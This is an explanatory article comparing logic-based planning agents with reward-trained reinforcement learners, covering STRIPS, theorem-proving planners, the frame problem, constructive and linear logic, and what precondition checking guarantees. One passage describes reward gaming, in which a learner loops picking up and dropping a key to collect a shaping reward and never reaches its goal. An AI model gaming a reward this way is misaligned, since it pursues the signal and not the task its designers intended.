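# Logic-based agents as an alternative to reward-maximising reinforcement learning, and the safety claims made for them

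## What is a logic-based agent, and what is claimed for it?

A logic-based agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning from explicit statements about what is true now, what each action requires and what each action changes. Before acting, it works out a whole sequence of actions that leads to its goal. The better-known way to build an agent today is reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward when things go well and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers were building logic-based agents around 1970, for a robot that pushed boxes around a laboratory, and some researchers now propose them as the safer choice for machines whose mistakes can do harm.

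### A key, a door and a goal

Both kinds of agent can tackle the same small task, on a grid of two rows and three columns:

| A (start) | B | G (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| K (key) | wall | wall |

The agent starts in A and has to reach G. There is a locked door between B and G, and the key is in K. The agent has six possible actions: move up, down, left or right, pick up a key, and open a door. The shortest solution takes six steps: move down to K, pick up the key, move up to A, move right to B, open the door, and move right to G.

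A fact is a statement that is true or false in a given situation, such as "the agent has the key". A state is the set of facts true at one moment. The agent can reach only ten states on this grid. Before it picks up the key, it can be in A, B or K. While it has the key and the door is still locked, it can be in the same three cells. Once the door is open, it can be in any of the four cells.

### Learning from reward

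The reward-trained agent starts out knowing nothing about keys, doors or walls. After each action the environment returns a reward, say 1 for reaching G and 0 for everything else. What the agent has to learn is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, single out Q-learning as one of the most widely used methods. A Q-learning agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a in s and acts well from then on. After every action the agent corrects the estimate:

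Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ it could take there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor γ, here a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let every estimate start at zero. Suppose the agent has blundered its way to B with the key in hand and the door open, and now steps right into G. The reward is 1 and the run ends, so there is no later reward to add:

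0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5

On a later run, the agent opens the door at B. This earns no immediate reward, but the best estimate in the resulting state is now 0.5, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. Over many runs, value spreads backwards in this way from the goal to the start.

The estimates all stay at zero until the agent first reaches G, so at first they give it no guidance. Trying actions to learn about them is called exploration. A common method is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally. While all the estimates are zero, the agent might as well always act at random. On this grid, an agent choosing randomly among the six actions takes 84 actions on average to reach G for the first time. Of those, 62 do nothing, because the agent walks into a wall, tries to pick up a key that isn't there,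 or pushes at the locked door. In a simulation this takes a few microseconds, but a physical robot would actually hit the walls.

Once its estimates have settled, the agent values stepping down from the start towards the key at 0.59, walking into the outer wall at 0.53, and stepping right to B at 0.48. It rates the collision above a possible step in the wrong direction because the collision wastes one move and the detour wastes two. The agent has learned that walking into walls wastes time, but nothing in its estimates marks the collision as impossible. A designer can discourage collisions by penalising them, but the agent then has to collide with things to learn about the penalty.

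### Acting from rules

The logic-based agent gets a description of each action in advance. A precondition is a fact that must hold before the agent can carry out the action. An effect is what the action changes: an add effect makes a fact true, and a delete effect makes one false. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Stuttgart, use three sets for this, pre(a), add(a) and del(a). The agent may take action a in state s when

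pre(a) ⊆ s

that is, when every precondition is among the facts that hold in s. The next state is

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The new state is the old one with the facts that the action deletes taken out, and then the facts that it adds put in. Here is the complete list for the grid.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| step from x to y (between A and B, or A and K) | agent at x | agent at y | agent at x |
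| step from x to y (between B and G) | agent at x; door open | agent at y | agent at x |
| pick up key | agent at K; key at K | agent has key | key at K |
| open door | agent at B; agent has key; door locked | door open | door locked |

Such a list of all the actions, with their preconditions and effects as the agent represents them, is called an action model. In the state {agent at B, agent has key, door locked}, all three preconditions of "open door" hold, so the agent can take that action. Doing so removes "door locked" and adds "door open", which gives {agent at B, agent has key, door open}. In the starting state, {agent at A, key at K, door locked}, the agent can't open the door because it is in the wrong cell and has no key. The agent can't even consider stepping from B into the wall below it, because the table has no row for that action.

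Aiello and Georgievski add facts before deleting them, the reverse of the order used here. The results differ only when one action adds and deletes the same fact, as a step from a cell to itself would. Deleting first would then leave the agent in that cell, whereas adding first would leave it with no location. This grid has no such step, but small mistakes like this are easy to make when writing an action model by hand.

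A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. The six-action solution is a plan because each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it, and the last state contains "agent at G". The agent gets the key so that it can open the door, and opens the door so that it can enter G. Working through intermediate goals in this way, where each makes the next possible, is called goal chaining. A planner is a program that looks for plans, which it can do by searching for a proof that the goal is reachable.

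All of this assumes what Aiello and Georgievski call classical planning, in which the agent knows the full starting state, every action has exactly one outcome, and only the agent's actions change anything. These assumptions are easy to meet on a grid designed for the purpose.

### From the advice taker to Shakey

The idea goes back to *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which proposed a program called the advice taker. It would draw conclusions from stated facts and carry out any conclusion that was a command. In the paper's example, a person at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. From 17 premises (the car is at home, one can walk around the home, one can drive around the county, and so on), the program would deduce that walking to the car makes it possible to drive to the airport. It would then deduce the command to walk to the car and carry it out.

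McCarthy did not rely on trial and error because, he argued, interesting behaviours are far too rare among all those a machine could try, even if it could in principle learn any behaviour this way. A random agent, for example, can spend 84 moves on a problem that takes six. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who discussed the paper, objected to McCarthy's premises, and his objection applies to every action model written since. McCarthy had assumed that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. If "at" means something like "right next to", as it seems to for a person at a desk, repeated use of this rule puts everything next to everything else. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might well reach correct conclusions from false premises, but he thought it bad advice to let it do so consistently.

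The advice taker was a proposal, but researchers at the Stanford Research Institute tried to plan for a real robot by theorem proving, and they had trouble handling everything that an action leaves unchanged. In an earlier system by their colleague Cordell Green, the rules had to state that moving the robot does not move the boxes, and the program might have to prove this again after each move. The grid has eight facts and eight individual actions (six steps, the pick-up and the door), and each action changes two facts, so it would need 48 statements about what stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, removed the need for such statements with the convention of listing only the facts that an action changes and assuming that all the others stay as they were. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, described the representation as "ad hoc", the product of frustration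 and the need for a planner that worked. The convention is still the core of the add and delete lists above. It also means that if opening the door sets off an alarm and nobody has listed that effect, the agent will reason as if the alarm had not gone off.

The working planner followed a year later, in Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971). Its robot, Shakey, was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera that shook when the cart moved. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* page calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. Its surroundings were real but heavily arranged. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reports that the team painted the objects red, grey or white to suit the camera and range-finder, and chose floor tiles with no markings the camera could detect.

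One task that Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS was to get from one room to a spot in another, which resembles the grid without its lock. The planner returned five steps (go to a door, go through it into the corridor, go to a second door, go through that, go to the spot). It took 123 seconds to find this plan, about 105 of them spent on theorem proving.

Another task was to turn on a light whose switch was out of reach. STRIPS found a plan in which the robot pushes a box to the switch, climbs onto the box and turns on the light. According to a footnote, the actual robot could not climb boxes or work light switches.

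An action is valid if its preconditions hold when the agent takes it. In the footnote's example, climbing the box was valid in the model because every precondition Fikes and Nilsson had written down was satisfied, but it was not valid in the world because climbing also requires legs or an equivalent, which the robot lacked. Validity in the model matches validity in the world only to the extent that the action model and the agent's picture of the current state are accurate.

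A planner is sound if it returns only plans that are correct according to its action model, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property implies the other. A program that answers "no plan" to every problem is sound, because it never returns a wrong plan, but it is useless. A sound planner can also return plans with unnecessary steps. In the light-switch plan, the robot climbs onto the box and straight off again before it starts pushing, but the plan is still correct according to the model. The safety claims rely mostly on soundness, which means only that plans are correct according to the model.

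### The four claims

Advocates of logic-based agents make, or could make, four claims about safety:

1. The agent takes no invalid actions.
2. It needs no dangerous exploration.
3. People can inspect its reasons.
4. It has no reward signal to exploit.

Patrascu (2025), in *Constructive Symbolic Reinforcement Learning via Intuitionistic Logic and Goal-Chaining Inference*, argues for the first three claims using a grid with keys and doors, similar to the one above. AIhub's *Think like a human* (2023), an article about research on logic programming for robots, including surgical robots, makes a broader case for logic-based agents based on their predictability and readable plans.

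The agent takes no invalid actions because it checks that an action's preconditions hold in the current state, pre(a) ⊆ s, before it acts. On the grid, it never pushes at the locked door without the key, while the random learner does so repeatedly. This is the clearest of the claims, but also the easiest to read too much into, because the agent runs the test on its own description of the world, which may be wrong.

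A logic-based agent is said to need less exploration because its action model already describes what actions do. A reward-trained agent learns what the key is for by trying the door with and without it. According to Yu and colleagues, this kind of learning usually takes millions of interactions, even for relatively simple problems. The logic-based agent can work out from its model that it needs the key, and succeed on its first run. But someone has to have found out what keys do and written it down. Otherwise, the agent is stuck until it or its designer learns this.

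On paper, the two designs differ most in how easy they are to inspect. The Q-learning agent's knowledge of the grid is a table of 54 numbers, six for each of the nine states in which it still has something to do. A value of 0.59 next to "step down" shows that the step is good, but not why. The logic-based agent records that the step leads to the key, that the key is a precondition of opening the door, and that the open door is a precondition of entering G. According to an AIhub article, a planner of this kind can also offer several strategies for the same mission and let a person choose, but combining logical deduction with uncertain perception is still computationally heavy.

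Patrascu drops the reward because trial and error is slow, feedback is rare and learned values are hard to read, but rewards are also difficult to design. Yu and colleagues note that different reward functions can encode the same task and that the choice can strongly affect the result. Suppose the designer of the grid tries to speed up learning by adding a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, and the agent can also put the key down again. With γ at 0.9, picking up the key and carrying on to the goal is worth about 0.86, while picking it up and putting it down for ever is worth about 1.05. An agent that learns to maximise this reward will therefore stay in K and never open the door. A logic-based agent with the goal "agent at G" has no total reward to increase, and a plan that never leaves K does not reach the goal.

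### Valid is not the same as safe

Together, the four claims are supposed to imply that logic-based agents are safe. An action is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm. Validity is a different property, and an action can have either one without the other.

Patrascu counts attempts to walk into walls or through locked doors as invalid actions, so a score of zero means the agent never attempted these impossible moves. Walking into a wall on the grid is harmless, because the agent stays where it is and loses a move. Invalid actions overlap more with unsafe ones on real hardware, where a robot that drives into a wall may break something, but even there the harm comes from the robot's speed and weight, not from the action's unmet precondition.

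Suppose a program manages files on a computer. Its action "delete file" has two preconditions, that the file exists and that the program has permission to delete it. Its one delete effect removes the fact that the file exists. If the file is the only copy of somebody's thesis, both preconditions can still hold, in which case the action is valid in both the model and the world, and it has exactly the predicted effect. If the goal is to free up disk space, a sound planner may return a plan that includes this deletion, and every step of the plan will be valid. To prevent this, somebody has to foresee the problem and add "another copy exists" to the preconditions or "the thesis exists" to the goal.

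## How does such an agent find a plan by proof?

In the file-management example, the plan includes the deletion because it is a step in a proof that the program can free up disk space. Green's *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969) showed how to get such a proof from a general-purpose theorem prover and extract the plan from it. Later planners mostly dropped the general-purpose prover because it was too slow, but they still look for a chain of valid actions from the start to the goal.

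### Green's method

Green labelled every fact with the state in which it holds, so AT(object, b, s₁) means that the object is at place b in state s₁. He treated an action as a function that turns one state into another. For example, push(object, b, c, s) stands for the state that results from pushing the object from b to c in state s. His simplest example has three axioms, which are statements that the prover takes as given:

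1. AT(object, b, s₁).
2. For every state s, if AT(object, b, s), then AT(object, c, push(object, b, c, s)).
3. For every state s, if AT(object, c, s), then AT(object, d, push(object, c, d, s)).

The goal is to get the object to d. Green's program, QA3, therefore has to prove that there is a state s in which AT(object, d, s) holds. It assumes the opposite, that the object is not at d in any state, and derives a contradiction. Each step uses resolution, which combines two statements by cancelling a part that one asserts and the other denies. An ordinary proof of this kind would only establish that a suitable state exists. Green attached an extra term to the opening assumption, the "answer literal", which keeps track of what that state would have to be:

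| Axiom used | Assumption at this point | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| none | object not at d in s | s |
| 3 | object not at c in s | push(object, c, d, s) |
| 2 | object not at b in s | push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s)) |
| 1 | contradiction | push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁)) |

The last answer is the plan, read from the innermost brackets outwards: push the object from b to c, then from c to d. In this proof the program filled in the last action first. A different search strategy might have used another order, but Green had already proved that the answers follow from the axioms whatever the strategy.

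Writing good axioms turned out to be hard. Several people tried to describe the Tower of Hanoi puzzle for QA3. In this puzzle, one moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Many of their descriptions produced no solution. With one of the better ones, QA3 solved the three-disc version easily. It generated 98 statements, kept 25, and needed 13 of those for the proof. Green warned that four discs could be much harder.

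On the Stanford robot, Green had the QA3 prover call ordinary FORTRAN routines to find routes around obstacles, because finding them by theorem proving would have been very inefficient. The prover treated the returned routes as if they were axioms, so the plan depended on those routines being correct.

### What an action leaves unchanged

Suppose the room also contains a lamp. QA3 can't prove from the three axioms above that the lamp is still in its place after a push, because those axioms cover only the object. It needs a further statement, called a frame axiom, for each fact that an action leaves unchanged. The frame problem is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, preferably without writing it all down. The 48 statements that the grid would need without the STRIPS convention are frame axioms. *Plan Generation with the Linear Connection Method* (Fronhofer, 1997) points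 out that the number of frame axioms generally comes close to the number of facts times the number of actions.

Writing them is tedious and prone to error, but Fronhofer considers the effect on the search more serious. Suppose a prover is working backwards on the grid and has to show that the agent has the key. The useful route is through the pick-up action. The other seven actions don't affect who has the key, so there are also seven frame axioms of the form "if the agent had the key before this action, it has it afterwards". Each of them offers the prover another way to go, and the same choice comes up again at the next step back. By Fronhofer's formula, k irrelevant actions and a plan of l steps add

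k + k² + … + kˡ

branches to the search. With k = 7 and l = 6, that is 137,256 branches, for a grid with ten states. According to Fronhofer, failures of this kind discredited logic for planning in general.

Fikes and Nilsson avoided the problem by having the planner compute each new state directly from add and delete lists, instead of proving what the state contains. To find out whether the agent still has the key, the planner looks it up. It only has to check that each action's preconditions hold at its point in the plan and that the goal holds at the end. A complete series of these checks is still a proof that the goal is reachable, though a much more specialised one than Green's.

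Some of the slowness may have come from the prover. *Planning via Natural Deduction*, from the RAIR Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describes a test of Green's method with OSCAR, a prover that works backwards from a goal by breaking it into simpler ones. On a set of artificial route-finding problems, OSCAR was on average significantly faster than a resolution prover, although it began to struggle when the network of routes was both broad and deep. There seems to be very little to keep track of in such problems beyond what each action changes, so they barely test the frame problem.

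### Forward from the start

Once actions have add and delete lists, a planner can search in either direction. In forward chaining, it begins with the starting state, finds every valid action, computes the states they lead to, and continues from there until it reaches a state where the goal holds. On the grid, a planner that examines the nearest states first goes through these:

| Steps taken | State | Valid actions |
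|---|---|---|
| 0 | agent at A, no key | step to B; step to K |
| 1 | agent at B, no key | step to A |
| 1 | agent at K, no key | step to A; pick up key |
| 2 | agent at K, has key | step to A |
| 3 | agent at A, has key | step to B; step to K |
| 4 | agent at B, has key | step to A; open door |
| 5 | agent at B, has key, door open | step to A; step to G |
| 6 | agent at G | goal reached |

The door is locked up to and including step 4, and open after that. The planner ignores steps that lead back to a state it has already reached. Going to B without the key is a dead end, because the only valid action there leads back to A.

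This works well on the grid because there are never more than two valid actions. Aiello and Georgievski give a much larger example from freight transport, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. Each combination of container, truck and location is a separate loading action, so loading alone gives 45 million possible actions.

### Backward from the goal

In backward chaining, the planner starts from the goal and looks for an action that could have brought it about. Let g be the set of facts that must hold. An action a is a candidate if it adds at least one fact in g and deletes none of them. Just before the action, the following facts must hold:

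(g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

The action takes care of whatever it adds, and its preconditions join the list of things to achieve. Applied to the grid, this gives:

| What must hold | Action chosen |
|---|---|
| agent at G | step from B to G |
| agent at B, door open | open door |
| agent at B, agent has key, door locked | step from A to B |
| agent at A, agent has key, door locked | step from K to A |
| agent at K, agent has key, door locked | pick up key |
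| agent at K, key at K, door locked | step from A to K |
| agent at A, key at K, door locked | none (this is the starting state) |

The right-hand column, read from the bottom up, is the six-step plan. The left-hand column shows the goal chaining. The planner looks for the key because the door requires it, whereas a forward search finds the key only by trying everything.

The table shows only the successful choices. In the third row, the planner could instead have chosen "pick up key" to achieve "agent has key". The new list would then be "agent at B, agent at K, key at K, door locked", which puts the agent in two cells at once. No rule in the action model excludes this, so a planner may spend time trying to achieve it. Green had the same problem with the Tower of Hanoi, where working backwards from the goal led QA3 to positions with a large disc on top of a small one. These impossible positions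 can't appear in a plan, because no sequence of valid actions leads to them from a proper starting state, but they make the search bigger. Green added a condition to his axioms to rule them out.

### The Sussman anomaly

The grid problem has a single goal. A puzzle with three blocks, called the Sussman anomaly after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, shows why an agent with several goals can fail if it tries to achieve them one at a time.

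A red block and a green block stand on a table, and a blue block is on top of the red one. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The two goals are to have red on green and green on blue.

Suppose the planner tries to put red on green first. It moves blue to the table and puts red on green. To put green on blue, it then has to take red off, which undoes the goal it has just achieved. If it tries to put green on blue first, it needs only one move, because both blocks are clear. But red is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and the planner has to take the stack apart to get it out.

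The shortest solution takes three moves: blue to the table, green onto blue, red onto green. The first move is a step towards "red on green", but the planner has to put green on blue before it can finish that goal. A planner that finishes each goal before starting the next, and never undoes a finished goal, will not find a plan. It is still sound, because it never returns an incorrect plan, but it is not complete. If it may undo a goal and redo it later, it can find a plan with five moves, two of which are wasted.

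Backward chaining avoids the trap as long as the planner keeps both goals on its list and considers each as the last to be achieved. Putting green on blue can't be the last move, because red would already be on green, and green has to be clear before it can be moved. So the last move puts red on green, and the planner can work out the other two moves from there. A version of the difficulty also affects Green's method. Fronhofer explains that the prover has to find a single situation in which both goals hold, so if a plan it has found for one goal doesn't suit the other, it has to go back and look for another plan.

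### Estimating the distance to the goal

Large problems have too many states for a planner to examine them all, in either direction. Planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first. A common heuristic is the length of a solution to an easier version of the problem.

The delete relaxation is such an easier version. It keeps the preconditions and the add effects but drops all the delete effects, so that facts, once true, stay true. On the grid, an agent that steps from A to K is then in both cells. Starting from the initial state, the planner can apply every available action in rounds and collect the facts they add:

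| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | agent at A, key at K, door locked |
| 1 | agent at B, agent at K |
| 2 | agent has key |
| 3 | door open |
| 4 | agent at G |

To get a heuristic value, the planner works back from "agent at G" and counts the actions it needed. These are the step to K, picking up the key, the step to B, opening the door and the step to G, so the estimate is 5. The true distance is 6 because the agent must also walk back from K to A. The relaxed plan leaves out that walk because, in the relaxed problem, the agent is still at A after stepping to K.

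The same calculation lets us compare the two opening moves. From K without the key, the shortest relaxed plan has five actions (pick up the key, step to A, step to B, open the door, step to G), and the true distance is also 5. From B, the relaxed plan again has five actions, because in the relaxed problem the agent still counts as being at the door after it leaves to fetch the key. The true distance from B is 7. The heuristic therefore rates moving to B as highly as moving to K, which is the right move, and the planner may try B first. If it does, it soon recovers, because the only valid action at B leads back to A, and the estimate falls to 4 once the agent has picked up the key.

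Dropping the delete effects makes it much easier to tell whether a plan exists. Aiello and Georgievski note that if preconditions also never require a fact to be false, a program can answer this in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still hard in general, so planners usually accept a reasonably short one.

Some planners restore part of the missing information. *GraphPlan*, a lecture from the University of Toronto, describes a method that also builds up facts in rounds but keeps a record of conflicts. Two actions conflict if either deletes a precondition or an add effect of the other. For example, stepping from A to B conflicts with stepping from A to K, because each deletes "agent at A", which the other needs. After one round the agent may be at B or at K, but not both. If the planner carries these conflicts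 forward on the grid, the agent can't be at B with the key until round 4, and "agent at G" first appears in round 6, which is the true distance. Finding every conflict would be as hard as solving the planning problem, so the method looks only for those it can find quickly.

A bad heuristic doesn't make a planner unsound, because the planner uses the relaxed problem only to decide where to search next and builds the plan from the full action model, including delete effects. Poor estimates make the search longer, and it may run out of time or memory, but any plan it returns is valid in the model.

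### Two doors, one of them unlocked

So far the agent has known every relevant fact. Now suppose it stands in a hall with a door on the left and a door on the right. Both lead to the goal, but the agent can only go through a door that is unlocked. All it knows about the locks is that at least one door is unlocked.

In classical logic, the ordinary logic of most mathematics, there is a short proof that some action reaches the goal. Either the left door is unlocked or it isn't. If it is, going left works. If it isn't, the right door must be unlocked, so going right works.

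This proof is valid, but the agent still doesn't know which way to go. *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) describes a planner's output as a sequence of actions that works in any world fitting the description of the initial state. Here the description fits one world where only the left door is unlocked and another where only the right door is, so neither "go left" nor "go right" works in both.

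Green had noticed this in 1969. In his example, action i takes a machine from its start to either b or c, and nobody knows which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k". Green proposed either instructing the prover to reject any statement that contains two incompatible answers, or adding axioms for testing where the machine is. The added axioms allow a better answer, "i, then j if the machine is at b and k otherwise", but this assumes that the machine can tell where it is. In another of his examples, a robot knows how to get from a to b but not from b to c, though it can ask for directions at b. The plan is to go to b, ask, and follow the directions.

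Constructive logic, also called intuitionistic logic, changes the rules of proof instead. A proof that something exists has to include an example, called a witness, and a proof of "P or Q" has to include a proof of P or a proof of Q. One can't assume that every statement is either true or false, so the opening sentence of the argument about the two doors is no longer allowed. Knowing only that the doors aren't both locked, an agent can't constructively prove that some action reaches the goal.

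The agent could instead start from the premise "the left door is unlocked or the right door is unlocked". In classical logic, this is equivalent to the previous premise. In constructive logic, it is stronger, because it implies that evidence for one of the two is available. A constructive proof can then treat the two cases separately, and the plan extracted from it sends the agent left if the evidence is about the left door and right if it is about the right door. The agent still has to get that evidence, perhaps by trying a handle. Constructive logic can't determine which door is unlocked, but it ensures that the proof makes the need to find out explicit.

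Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger developed this approach for writing programs as well as for planning. In *Fundamentals of Deductive Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1992), the proof that a suitable output exists must be "sufficiently constructive" to indicate a method for computing it. *How to Clear a Block* (Manna and Waldinger, 1986) presents a theory for planning in which plans are objects in their own right, whereas in Green's basic method the prover looks for a state whose name contains the plan. Manna and Waldinger also built the frame axioms into the resolution rule, so the prover no longer has to handle them as separate statements.

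Manna and Waldinger were particularly interested in conditional plans and in recursive ones, which refer to themselves. For example, a recursive plan for clearing a block might be to check whether another block is on top of it and, if so, clear that second block and then move it to the table. This works for a tower of any height, but proving that it does requires mathematical induction. They report that even simple problems like this one required challenging generalisations of what they were trying to prove.

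Patrascu bases an agent on intuitionistic logic, but that choice adds no protection on a fully known grid like the key-and-door one. The agent knows the whole starting state and no effect contains an "or", so a classical proof that the goal is reachable also yields a definite plan.

Another reason for using constructive logic is that a constructive proof can serve as a program. In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues use this to turn a finished plan into a program that a computer can check against the plan's start and goal. Their language avoids the two-door problem by having no "or".

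### Keys that get used up

In both classical and constructive logic, a proof can use the same fact as often as it likes. This is fine in mathematics, where a theorem doesn't wear out, but it causes trouble with actions. Suppose that there are two locked doors and that the key breaks in the lock the first time the agent uses it. A careless description in classical logic might contain these statements:

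- The agent has the key.
- If the agent has the key, it can get door 1 open.
- If the agent has the key, it can get door 2 open.

It follows that the agent can open door 1 and that it can open door 2, but nothing in the proof shows that it can't do both. Green's state labels prevent this mistake, because having the key before opening the first door is a different fact from having it afterwards, but they require the frame axioms.

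Linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats facts as resources. The symbol ⊗ joins resources that are available together, and P ⊸ Q means that one can use up P to get Q. In this notation, opening the door on the original grid is

agent at B ⊗ agent has key ⊗ door locked ⊸ agent at B ⊗ agent has key ⊗ door open

The action uses up all three facts on the left and produces the three on the right. The agent keeps the key because "agent has key" appears on both sides. For the key that breaks, one leaves it off the right-hand side:

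agent at B ⊗ agent has key ⊗ door locked ⊸ agent at B ⊗ door open

Before the action, the proof can use "agent at B", "agent has key" and "door locked". Afterwards it can use only "agent at B" and "door open". Opening another locked door would require "agent has key" again, and that fact is gone, so there is no proof that the agent can open both doors.

An action doesn't change facts that are missing from its left side, so frame axioms aren't needed. As with the STRIPS convention, whoever writes the rules must state each action's effects correctly. If the rule for opening a door has "agent at B" on the left and the writer forgets to repeat it on the right, the agent has no recorded location after the door is opened.

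Planning researchers had arrived at the same idea slightly before Girard. As Fronhofer recounts, Wolfgang Bibel proposed in 1986 that a proof should count as a plan only if it uses each instance of a fact at most once. In 1993, Masseron and colleagues published a version of this approach in linear logic. They stated the starting state and the actions as axioms and used linear logic to derive the states that the actions lead to. Fronhofer reports that Bibel's method, the linear logic version and a third method based on equations are equivalent apart from minor differences. Without frame axioms, the k in his formula drops to zero, which eliminates the 137,256 extra branches.

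Linear logic also combines well with the constructive approach. In *Planning as Deductive Synthesis in Intuitionistic Linear Logic*, Dixon, Smaill and Bundy (2006) implemented a logic that is both linear and constructive, using Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Their system extracts plans from proofs and supports two kinds of planning for agents with incomplete knowledge. Contingent planning produces plans with branches, such as "try the left door, and go right if it's locked". Conformant planning looks for one fixed sequence of actions that works in every case the agent can't rule out. No such sequence exists in the door example, but one would if a switch in the hall unlocked both doors. Dixon and colleagues wrote their search methods inside the proof checker, so a bad search method may fail to find a plan but can't return one that the logic doesn't support.

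The doctoral thesis *Deductive synthesis of recursive plans in linear logic* extends the approach to recursive plans like the one for clearing a block, where a plan of fixed size can solve problems of any size. Its program, Lino, searches for proofs automatically, but the search doesn't include choosing the induction rule. Facts that are either true or false are often too crude for physical robots, because positions and speeds vary continuously. Saranlı and Pfenning's *Using Constrained Intuitionistic Linear Logic for Hybrid Robotic Planning Problems* therefore combines linear logic with solvers for continuous constraints, so that a single proof can deal with both kinds of condition.

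## What does precondition checking guarantee?

A planner outputs a list of actions, which anyone who has the action model can check as described for STRIPS, by testing each action's preconditions in turn and the goal at the end. A short proof shows that if the action model and the starting description match the world, a plan that passes this check contains no invalid action and achieves the goal.

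### The theorem

Let the plan be a₁, …, aₙ, and let s₀ be the agent's description of the starting state. Each action produces the next description:

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ)

The plan passes if pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every action and the goal facts are all in sₙ. So far everything concerns the model. A conclusion about the world needs two premises:

1. The facts in s₀ are exactly the facts that are true in the world at the start.
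2. Whenever an action's preconditions hold in the world, the agent can carry out the action, and the facts of the world then change exactly as the action model lists.

Let wᵢ be the set of facts that are true in the world after i actions. We prove by induction that wᵢ = sᵢ for every i. At the start, w₀ = s₀ by the first premise. Now suppose that wᵢ₋₁ = sᵢ₋₁. The plan passed the check, so pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ = wᵢ₋₁, and aᵢ is valid in the world. By the second premise, carrying it out turns wᵢ₋₁ into (wᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ), which is sᵢ. Therefore wₙ = sₙ after the last action, and the goal facts in sₙ are true in the world.

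Vladimir Lifschitz proved a theorem of this kind for STRIPS in the 1980s. Abdulaziz and Lammich restate it in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages* and prove it in Isabelle/HOL, so a computer has checked every step.

Together, the premises amount to the three assumptions of classical planning plus an accurate action model. Each of them can fail even on the grid:

| Assumption | A case that breaks it |
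|---|---|
| Complete information: the agent knows the whole starting state | The key is not in K |
| No other cause of change | Somebody locks the door again before the agent walks through |
| Deterministic effects: each action has exactly one outcome | The lock sometimes jams |
| Accurate action model | The door also needs a code, which nobody listed as a precondition |

The agent's description doesn't always have to match the world exactly. On the grid, preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, never false, so it is enough that every fact in the description is true in the world, even if other facts are true as well. The proof still works with sᵢ ⊆ wᵢ in place of sᵢ = wᵢ. If opening the door sets off an alarm that nobody listed, the agent still takes only valid actions and still reaches G. This makes the theorem more robust, but it also means that the guarantee doesn't rule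 out unlisted side effects such as the alarm.

Abdulaziz and Lammich also allow preconditions that require a fact to be false, such as "no other program has the file open". They therefore need the further condition that a false fact stays false unless the action adds it. They adopt the closed-world assumption, under which every fact missing from the description counts as false. A file-management agent that has never checked which programs are running would then treat "no other program has the file open" as satisfied.

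*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) addresses such gaps with a stricter standard for what counts as known. Its verifier accepts a plan only if every precondition is a grounded fact, meaning one judged true from sensor data, or follows from grounded facts by fixed rules of inference. The agent may leave other facts unknown, but it still depends on its sensors for the ones it uses.

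An agent without a complete plan can also avoid invalid actions by testing each action's preconditions just before taking it. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) proves that when an agent built around a large language model does this, the preconditions of every call it makes hold in its current record of the situation. The result follows from the run-time checks alone, so it holds whichever planner the agent uses. But the checks don't bring the agent closer to its goal. On the grid, an agent that only tested preconditions could walk back and forth between A and B for ever without taking an invalid action.

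### Checking a plan line by line

A validator is a program that carries out the check on a finished plan. Suppose the agent starts in K, where the key is, and a planner proposes five steps. The validator begins with {agent at K, key at K, door locked} and goes through them:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up key | agent at K ✓, key at K ✓ | agent at K, agent has key, door locked |
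| 2 | step from K to A | agent at K ✓ | agent at A, agent has key, door locked |
| 3 | step from A to B | agent at A ✓ | agent at B, agent has key, door locked |
| 4 | open door | agent at B ✓, agent has key ✓, door locked ✓ | agent at B, agent has key, door open |
| 5 | step from B to G | agent at B ✓, door open ✓ | agent at G, agent has key, door open |

The goal, "agent at G", is in the last state, so the plan passes.

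The plan that the delete relaxation produced from the usual starting cell, A, is faulty. Its steps are (1) step to K, (2) pick up the key, (3) step from A to B, (4) open the door, and (5) step to G. After step 2, the state is {agent at K, agent has key, door locked}. Step 3 requires "agent at A", which is not in the state, so the validator rejects the plan there and doesn't need to check steps 4 and 5.

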